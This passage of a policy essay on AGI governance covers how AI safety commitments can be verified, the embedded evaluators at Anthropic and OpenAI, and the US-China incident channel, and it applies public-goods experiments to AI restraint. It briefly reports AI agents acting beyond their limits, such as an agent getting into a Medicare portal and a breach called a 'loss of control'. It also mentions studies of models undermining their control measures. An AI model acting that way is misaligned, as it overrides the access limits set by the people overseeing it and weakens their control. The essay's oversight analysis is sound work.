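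The most relevant comparison for AGI is with problems that last for decades. *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025) analysed 303 decisions in 23 democracies and rated each decision's environmental standard from −4 to 4. For long-term problems, a one standard deviation increase in the intensity of deliberation was associated with a rating about 0.5 points higher, while which interests were represented made no clear difference. For shorter-term problems, the estimated effect of deliberation was only 0.2 points, and decisions were stricter when environmental interests had more representation and business interests had less.

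The link between deliberation and stricter long-term decisions is fairly strong. The evidence that deliberation matters more for long-term than for short-term problems is weaker, because the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. Rose and colleagues rated what the parties decided, not whether anyone carried it out. The decisions on long-term problems also took more than four and a half years on average, which is a long time in AI development.

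### Which conditions hold for AI

The leading American developers meet some of Ansell and Gash's conditions. Power among them is fairly even as long as the lead keeps changing hands. They also depend on each other somewhat, because one company's accident can harm another, as Hugging Face found, or lead to stricter rules for all of them. But each can build and sell models without the others' help, and a company that dislikes the result of joint talks can lobby Congress or the White House instead. People who don't work for a developer have far less power in these talks.

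The United States and China have less basis for agreement. They would depend heavily on each other if losing control of AI in one country meant disaster for both, but this encourages cooperation only if both governments believe it. Trust is low, and Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead is a reason to wait. Both governments also have alternatives to working with each other. The United States can use its supply-chain coalition and export controls, while China can seek support at the UN. An emergency channel for AI accidents could provide the early success that Ansell and Gash recommend, since each side would benefit from a warning even if they agreed on nothing else.

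The two cases differ partly because of what happens when talks fail. Many of the collaborations Ansell and Gash reviewed took place in what researchers call the "shadow of the state", meaning the parties negotiated because they feared regulation or a court case. The American government could put the same pressure on its own developers by setting a deadline and promising to write the rules itself if they missed it, but no authority can make that threat to the United States and China.

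## Turning promises into commitments that can be checked

No authority can impose terms on the United States and China, so each government has to judge for itself whether the other keeps its promises. The public is in a similar position when an AI company promises to be careful. Such a promise is easier to rely on if it sets a threshold for when it applies, requires reporting, provides a way to check the reports, and includes a consequence for breaking it.

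### Threshold, report, check and consequence

Suppose a factory may release up to 10 kilograms of a chemical into a river each day. It must report its releases, an inspector tests the water, and a court fines the factory if it exceeds the limit. Without the limit, nobody could say whether 12 kilograms was too much. Without the reports, the inspector would have to test the river every day. Without the tests, the factory could report 9 kilograms no matter how much it had released. And without the fine, a factory that saved money by releasing more would have little reason to stop.

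A penalty can fail to deter violations because of one weak step in enforcement. Suppose an AI developer gains 10 by secretly breaking a limit and loses 40 if governments punish it. The penalty deters the developer only if the chance of punishment is above 25%. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the rule clearly covers what the developer did, a 50% chance that a report or record reveals it, a 70% chance that inspectors recognise the violation, and a 60% chance that governments then act. Together, these make the chance of punishment about 17%. Perfect inspectors would raise it to 24%, which is still too low. Better reporting, with a 90% chance of revealing the violation, would raise it to 30%, which is enough to deter the developer.

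In an assurance game, the consequence of a breach can be mild, and it is enough for the other parties to resume development when they discover it. Discovering it still requires thresholds, reports and checks, even in this less adversarial kind of race.

### What outsiders can learn from buildings and chips

Training the most capable models requires many specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Checks on a limit can therefore start with the chips and the buildings that house them.

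Governments could declare the location, owner and size of their large computing clusters (groups of chips linked to work on one job). Other governments could check these declarations against satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. A large undeclared site is hard to hide because a cluster of 100,000 chips, at a little over one kilowatt per chip including cooling, draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. But other governments can't tell from electricity use whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split the work among smaller sites, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability.

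Chip tracking follows each chip from the factory to its owner, and could reveal purchases that don't match the declared clusters. Small errors matter, because if a country had a million chips and lost track of 1% of them, the missing 10,000 would be about 13 times the threshold in the American export rules of November 2026.

A chip can also help prove its location by answering a coded signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. It can't be in China, but it could be in a data centre across the border in Malaysia. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because its owner can delay the answer. The test also requires hardware that resists tampering, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret code could answer from another machine.

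Inspectors on site can learn what the chips are doing. They could pick part of a training run at random, repeat it from a saved copy of the model and compare the results with the developer's records. They would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. If the records explain only 25 days out of 30, the developer could have used the other five for a secret second project.

Inspectors can miss violations, though. If a country has 100 declared clusters and inspectors visit 10 of them at random each month, they have a 47% chance of visiting a particular site during a six-month violation there. They may also see military and commercial secrets, which gives rivals a reason to refuse them entry.

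### What people on the inside can add

Some dangers don't show up in a count of chips or in tests of a finished model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and on how staff respond to warnings. Evaluators who work inside the company can examine these things, but only with its permission. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

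Whistleblowers can report violations without anyone's permission, and they are the best hope of exposing a project that appears in no records, since somebody has to build and run it. But they come forward only if they expect protection, and somebody else has to confirm what they say. A government that jails people for leaking secrets will also have fewer whistleblowers than one that tolerates a free press, so an agreement that relied on them would reveal more about the more open country.

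The methods are stronger together if they fail for different reasons. Four independent methods that each have a 40% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87% of the time. But a government can defeat several of them at once by hiding a small cluster on a military base and punishing anyone who mentions it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The checks that began in 2026 were inside companies. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally but has made no such commitment on pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for a stock market listing to mean that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The AI company employees who wrote to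 the US government also asked only for the tools for a slowdown, and left the slowdown itself for later.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

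Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

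These terms are unusually generous, and so far no other evaluator has them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably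 end the arrangement.

Anthropic is also paying Accenture to evaluate it. Accenture's independence is a further concern because the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside a lab shouldn't have other significant business with it.

### A threshold at the edge of measurement

A METR investigation shows how all four links worked in one case. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching that threshold, it planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

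METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private test scores, which is below the threshold of two by only a small fraction of the margin of error. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that one unusually large training run distorts the scores, and that they show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. With this much uncertainty, a company can honestly place itself on either side of the threshold.

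Anthropic later stated in a stock market filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current speed and what it expects of its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications. The threshold, the company's report and the outside check were all of some use, but the company still decided for itself what the consequence would be.

Through the investigation, METR also learned of three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public heard about the earliest roughly four months later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make it harder for rivals to pace themselves.

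METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's conclusion for themselves. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. For this report, the company could remove any non-public information, a broader right than it announced for METR's embedded team. The 11 weeks must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei made his pledge, so the report isn't a fair test of the new terms.

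Anthropic's reason for the redactions would be an even bigger problem for an agreement between states, because the evidence that best proves what a developer has achieved may also show a rival how to achieve it. An evaluator can examine the evidence and announce only the conclusion, but both sides have to trust the evaluator. METR's reputation may be enough for many American readers, but the Chinese government has little reason to rely on an American nonprofit that reports on an American company.

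### Narrower access at OpenAI

Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

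Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that the worst problems can appear long before release, this restriction keeps some of the most important results from the public.

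Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

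These rights to describe the gaps are valuable, because readers learn far more from a report that lists six refused requests than from one that silently leaves out six subjects. But the rights don't fill the gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the accord calls only for independent assessment, while Altman promised a particular level of access.

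A dispute over dismissed staff may weaken the programme further. In October OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct. But if employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluators will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

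Consequences may come instead from lawsuits or new laws. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Korea Times' opinion piece *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That American law requires managers of companies listed on a stock exchange to assess their financial controls, and requires many of these companies to have an auditor verify them. Similar rules for safety controls would turn a voluntary audit into a legal duty, but they would cover only listed companies, and someone would still have to define an adequate control.

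### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

A company can let evaluators in without asking its rivals, but the U.S. and Chinese governments had to agree on the same words, and so far they have agreed on few. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Scott Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). When the visit ended, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which match closely except that the U.S. statement uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

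Neither statement defines an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, when both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

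Washington might have had to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face breach under Triolo's threshold, even though both companies were American, but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would give each side more warnings and more information about the other's weaknesses. A high one would be easier to accept, but many accidents would stay secret until one became severe.

Governments also have to learn of an incident before they can report it. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia that its agent had got into the Medicare portal. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need laws that make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. A government could then penalize companies that kept quiet. Without such a law, it could truthfully tell the other country that it hadn't known about an incident.

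A promise to warn the other country about AI incidents can be partly checked when an incident crosses the border. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital and Beijing gave no warning, Washington might trace the attack and discover that Beijing had not reported it. Neither side has a comparable way to discover an accident inside the other's laboratories, though such an accident might be the earliest sign of a shared danger.

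In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel on 10 November as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. As far as is publicly known, neither government has sent a warning through the channel. Trump and Xi may return to the subject in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

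### The Shenzhen understanding and the leaders' call

The two presidents' understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November has even less backing than the channel. There is no written text, and Bessent described two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person, as The Straits Times reported. The second version would let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle unaided, as long as the attack didn't count as major. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*.

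Even a precise text would be hard to check. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but it can't show whether a person approved the launch. A person's approval also doesn't guarantee a human decision, because an officer who approves 300 recommended targets in an hour has 12 seconds for each. The understanding may still hold, because neither president has an obvious reason to let a machine start a war. The danger would come in a crisis, if each side feared that the other's weapons would act before its own officers could.

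The most complete proposal came from governments with less power to carry it out. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. They want mandatory testing with outside review, common standards, and a requirement that governments report serious incidents to one another. According to the Tribune, they also asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom did not.

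| Agreement or call | Threshold | Duty to report | Means of checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | Set by the company | METR publishes its findings | Broad access for six people | Left to the company |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Agreed questions, no limit on capability | Assessors publish, with restrictions | Narrow access, partly from December | Left to the company |
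| White House accord | None | None towards the public | Outside auditor or evaluator | None in law |
| Calls for a slowdown by Amodei and AI employees | Not settled | None yet | Tools still to be built | None yet |
| US-China incident channel | Not defined | Agreed in principle | None | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | "Major" action, not defined | None | None | None |
| Leaders' call at the UN | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | A meeting of states |

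### Agreement without trust, or without cost

On a hopeful reading, these agreements show that rivals who distrust each other can still cooperate on narrow matters. Each government benefits from a warning about an AI agent that has escaped control, just as both superpowers benefited when the United States shared its nuclear safety devices. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he saw dialogue as a way to build confidence.

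A sceptic would answer that the parties have agreed only where they give up nothing. The record since September mostly fits this. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and Trump resisted new guardrails in September to preserve the American lead. Companies accepted evaluators, but nobody has accepted a limit on training. OpenAI's terms also narrowed between Altman's pledge and the contracts.

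Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and then acknowledged that it had crossed its own threshold. This is fair evidence that a company will accept some disadvantage without a binding agreement. There is no comparable evidence yet for the two governments.

A commitment that is easy to keep can still be useful. Since neither side gains much by breaking it, it may survive without inspections or penalties. A channel for reporting incidents, for example, could prevent a war even after years without use. But this commitment will become hard to keep once one government has to decide whether to tell the other about an accident that the other hasn't noticed.

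## Which shared goods need everyone and which need only a few

A government that warns its rival about an accident bears the embarrassment alone, while everyone facing the same danger benefits. Safety research has a similar problem, because one party pays for it and many benefit. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons about such goods. But public goods differ in how many contributors they need. One country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world, whereas a disease can come back from any country that stops vaccinating.

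### Why everyone waits for someone else to pay

A laboratory game shows why people pay too little for public goods. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put students in groups of ten and let them buy poker chips for a common pool. A cheap chip cost its buyer 10 cents and paid 5 cents to each of the ten, including the buyer. The group received 50 cents in total, but the buyer had a net loss of 5 cents.

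If all ten students buy ten cheap chips each, every student pays €1, receives €5 and ends up €4 ahead. A student who free rides, buying none while the others buy ten each, pays nothing and receives €4.50. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so purely selfish players buy no chips, and each misses out on €4.

When too few people contribute to a public good, a national government can tax everyone and pay for the good itself. No government can tax the whole world, which LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required* gives as a reason to expect global public goods to be especially short of contributors.

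### Sum, best shot and weakest link

In the chip game, only the total matters. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other ways contributions can combine. Suppose three parties contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. If the good depends on the sum, everyone gets 16. If it depends on the largest contribution (the "best shot"), everyone gets 9. If it depends on the smallest (the "weakest link"), everyone gets only 2, and the party that contributed 9 units has wasted 7 of them.

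Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies a similar distinction to global problems. The table adds examples from AI.

| Type | Example outside AI | Example in AI | Whose effort it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | General safety research | Enough contributors to reach a useful total |
| Best shot | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering and publishing a safety technique | One capable party, or a few sharing the cost |
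| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Not building a dangerous system | Everyone able to undo the result |

Only weakest-link goods need everyone to collaborate. Suppose a safety technique costs $20 million to develop and is worth $30 million to the largest developer. That developer has reason to pay for it alone, and everyone else can use it once it is published. If the technique is worth only $8 million to each developer, nobody will pay for it alone, but three of them could share the cost and still gain, even if the rest of the industry doesn't join.

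General safety research is closer to a sum, since many teams can study different problems and add to one another's results. A country that contributes nothing makes the total smaller, but others can make up the difference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI* (2025) calls for faster investment in such research so that it keeps pace with AI capabilities.

Free riding is most tempting where the fewest contributors are needed. A new technique is a "best-shot" good: once one developer has published it, a second discovery adds nothing, so every developer has a reason to wait for someone else. A sea wall that ten farmers each maintain part of is a "weakest-link" good. A farmer who builds his part too low floods his own land too, and nobody else's effort can make up for it. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with goods that depend on the sum of contributions, the tendency to contribute too little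 is milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

This is encouraging for joint restraint on AI only if restraint resembles the sea wall. The careless farmer saves only some bricks, but a developer that breaks a moratorium might win the whole market. Barrett separates "mutual restraint" from weakest links, which seems right for AI as long as the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is great enough to turn the race into an assurance game, a developer no longer gains by breaking the moratorium, and the comparison with the sea wall holds.

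### When a published technique needs everyone after all

A published safety technique prevents accidents only at developers that use it. Only one group has to find the technique, which makes discovery a best-shot good, but adoption may be a weakest-link good, where everyone's safety depends on the developer that does the least. A technique that slows developers down is unlikely to spread to all of them without an agreement.

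How much a single refusal matters depends on how dangerous each careless developer is. Suppose five developers each have an independent chance of causing a disaster, and the technique reduces that chance to 1% for those who use it. The table gives the chance that at least one causes a disaster.

| Developers using the technique | Each careless developer has a 10% chance | Each careless developer has a 90% chance |
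|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 99.999% |
| Three | 21% | 99% |
| Four | 14% | 90% |
| All five | 5% | 5% |

If each careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, each additional adopter lowers the risk by 6 to 9 percentage points. The benefits roughly add up, so an agreement among three or four developers is well worth having. If the chance is 90%, the first four adopters achieve very little without the fifth. People who expect almost any careless developer to cause a disaster, as Miotti does, therefore have a strong reason to insist on including everyone, while those who think the risk from each is modest can settle for a smaller coalition.

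"Everyone" means everyone able to build the system, which is far fewer than all the countries in the world. They don't all have to pay, either. Rich countries can fund vaccination in poor ones, and a leading developer could give a weaker one better security tools. Such help works when the weakest participant lacks money or skill, but not when it wants to race.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

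*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether fear of a common disaster overcomes free riding. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account didn't reach €120 by the end, all of them risked losing whatever they had kept, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group.

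Half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk, one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A member who paid a fair share of €20 and saw the group succeed kept €20 for certain. A member who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The failures at 10% were therefore sensible, and at 50% the two outcomes were worth about the same. The failures at 90% are worrying because success would have left everyone much better off.

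Barrett and Dannenberg used their chip game to study a different uncertainty. Each student could buy ten cheap chips and then ten more at €1 each. Unless the group bought enough chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, every group suffered the disaster. These groups proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 in the groups with a known threshold, but bought only 77.

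The explanation is that one more chip achieves less when the threshold is uncertain. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the usual 5 cents, but the chip costs €1. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the group, the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

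By the same reasoning, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction. With a range from 145 to 155 chips, four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of safety. With a range from 140 to 160, no group had any chance. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 18% with the widest range.

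Later experiments complicate this result. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports a similar game with students in Vienna. When success depended on total contributions, uncertainty made no clear difference to the chance of success, which was 60% with a known threshold and 50% with a wide range. These students mostly kept their pledges, which may explain the contrast with the earlier result. They also had no practice rounds to learn how others behaved, though the researchers doubt that such a small difference could explain such a large contrast.

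Another version was a weakest-link game, in which every member had to reach the threshold. The success rate fell from 90% when the threshold was known to 15% when it could fall anywhere in a wide range, although average contributions hardly changed. Only 5% of the students contributed nothing, but if 5% of people contribute nothing at random, about 40% of ten-person groups will include at least one of them. Hirshleifer may be right that few people are tempted to free ride on a weakest-link good, but in a large group a few free riders are enough to prevent its provision.

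Pledges helped even though nobody could enforce them. In the weakest-link game with a known threshold, 30% of groups succeeded without pledges and 90% with them. When the threshold was uncertain, pledges raised the chance of success only from 2% to 15%.

### What carries over to AI

Nobody knows at what capability an AI system would escape control, or how much safety work would prevent it, so AI resembles the versions of the experiment with an uncertain threshold. The uncertainty is also worse than in the laboratory, where students knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant difference.

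Better measurement might help, but it would have to be very precise. The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment failed when the range of possible thresholds was about 13% of the expected threshold. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was far less precise, and it concerned a quantity the company could measure, not the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

Warnings may also arrive too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds to avoid a disaster. Some groups were first told that the threshold for avoiding it was between $0 and $240, then learned halfway through that it was between $108 and $132. Their chance of avoiding disaster was 61%, compared with 42% for groups that got no warning and 90% for groups that knew the threshold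 from the start. With only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. The average warned group would have been completely safe if each member had contributed about $2 more, but only two of the ten warned groups contributed enough to be completely safe.

Cooperating on AI is in some ways easier than cooperating in these games. Few developers can build the most dangerous systems, and if each independently has a 95% chance of doing its part, a group of three will all do so 86% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of ten. The 2012 experiment also suggests that parties needn't agree on how bad a disaster would be in order to cooperate. Disagreement about whether losing control of AI would kill millions or everyone may therefore hinder cooperation less than disagreement about where the danger begins.

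The experiments are reasonably strong evidence that vague danger is a poor motive for restraint, though the sums were small, most of the players were students, and the players had roughly equal power. No government officials took part, and no player could win a lasting advantage over the others. Governments could agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on computing power, so that each party would at least know what to do. But crossing it wouldn't automatically cause a disaster, so the parties would have to punish violations themselves.

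### Contracts, matching funds and exclusion

An assurance contract removes the risk of being the only one to pay. It works in three steps:

1. Somebody drafts a promise that takes effect only when a minimum number of parties have signed.
2. Each party signs, knowing that it owes nothing until then.
3. If enough sign, all the promises become binding. If not, they lapse.

Suppose joining costs each of ten countries 10, and each member's effort is worth 3 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone loses 7, but if all ten act, each gains 20. Under a contract that requires all ten signatures, a country that refuses gets nothing, so every country has a reason to sign. If eight signatures are enough, eight countries may sign and gain 14 each, while the other two contribute nothing and gain 24 each. Requiring all ten prevents free riding but gives every country a veto. A weakest-link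 good leaves little choice, because the minimum has to include everyone able to cause the disaster.

Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is close to an informal contract of this kind. The statement lacks an agreed list of companies, a date and a way to make the promise binding. A slowdown contract would also have to wait until enough parties had joined before taking effect, because a company that slowed down early could not get the lost time back.

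Matching funds raise the return on each contribution. A student who spends 10 cents on a cheap chip gets back 5 cents. If a sponsor adds two chips for every one bought, the student gets back 15 cents and has a selfish reason to buy. But if a developer receives only $1 million of the benefit from a $10 million safety project, a sponsor would have to add more than $9 for every $1 the developer spent. At that ratio, the sponsor may as well do the research itself. Matching suits goods that depend on total contributions, where each extra dollar benefits the giver, but it doesn't compensate a developer for giving up a race it expects to win.

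A treaty can give countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-depleting chemicals. Suppose staying out saves a country 10, but each member then cuts off trade worth 2 to it. With four members, the outsider loses 8 and does better to stay out, but with six it loses 12 and does better to join. The trade threat therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join once enough others have. Barrett and Dannenberg add that technical standards can have the same effect if they become more useful as more countries adopt them, and they cite the rules that limit oil pollution from tankers.

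An AI agreement could withhold chips, cloud computing or market access from countries that don't join. Withholding safety techniques would be a mistake, because careless outsiders need them most. Exclusion works only on countries that want what the members control, and a country with its own chips and a large home market may prefer to stay out.

### A pool that gains value as it grows

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), a University of Cambridge paper, proposes to make cooperation attractive through a benefit that grows as more developers join. AGI developers would form a consortium and pool their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each would register its training plans in advance and accept random audits. A developer found to have broken its plan would lose access to the pool within 72 hours.

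In the model, shared knowledge grows as more developers contribute. Everyone benefits from it, but those who share get a bonus proportional to its size. If the bonus is 10%, sharers get an extra 1 when the shared knowledge is worth 10, and an extra 10 when it is worth 100. So the reward for sharing rises as others share. The bonus is a form of exclusion because non-sharers don't get it, and without it, sharing would not become more attractive as the shared knowledge grew. Young argues for this effect intuitively but does not prove it formally.

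Young then states three conditions under which everyone can keep cooperating:

- Shared knowledge must grow fast enough: β > γ + ξ/μ, where β is its rate of growth, μ is its value to a developer, γ is the boost that sharing gives to a developer's own progress, and ξ is the harm from rivals' progress.
- Verification must be affordable: θ ≤ μβ/δ, where θ is its cost and δ, which is below 1, is the weight a developer gives to the next period.
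- Punishment must hurt enough: ξ ≥ λα/δ, where λα is the private gain from defecting.

The theorem's conditions on growth and punishment can be met only when developers already prefer cooperation, so it doesn't show how to escape a prisoner's dilemma. If defecting brings a gain of 2 and δ is 0.8, ξ must be at least 2.5. With μ at 1 and γ at 0.5, β must then be above 3. The proof sets the payoff from cooperating at μβ, which is therefore also above 3 and exceeds the gain from defecting. Cooperating also brings more than defecting for any other positive values that meet both conditions.

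Monitoring is another weakness. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80% of the time, yet the proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move. If the consortium audited a quarter of its members each period, it would catch a given cheat only 20% of the time. Young also acknowledges that a developer could train a small model below the detection limit and scale it up later.

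The paper presents the struggle to control AGI as a threat to human survival, but no payoff in the model includes a disaster. Sharing weights speeds up every member, including careless ones, so the pool might make a disaster more likely even if everybody cooperated. The pool would also create a new weakest link, because a thief would need to break into only one member. If each of ten members had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 18%.

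The idea is more convincing for results that are safe to share, such as tests and methods of control. A pool of these results could start with a few developers and become more useful as others joined. Young concedes that rival American and Chinese blocs might form instead of a single consortium. Each bloc could then have a successful pool of its own and still race the other.

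## Institutions that pool computing power, safety research and gains

Young's consortium is still only a proposal, but governments and companies already pool computing power and research money on a smaller scale, mostly among allies. Some researchers want to go further by having several countries build AGI together, or by sharing its profits with the whole world.

### Computing power for American researchers

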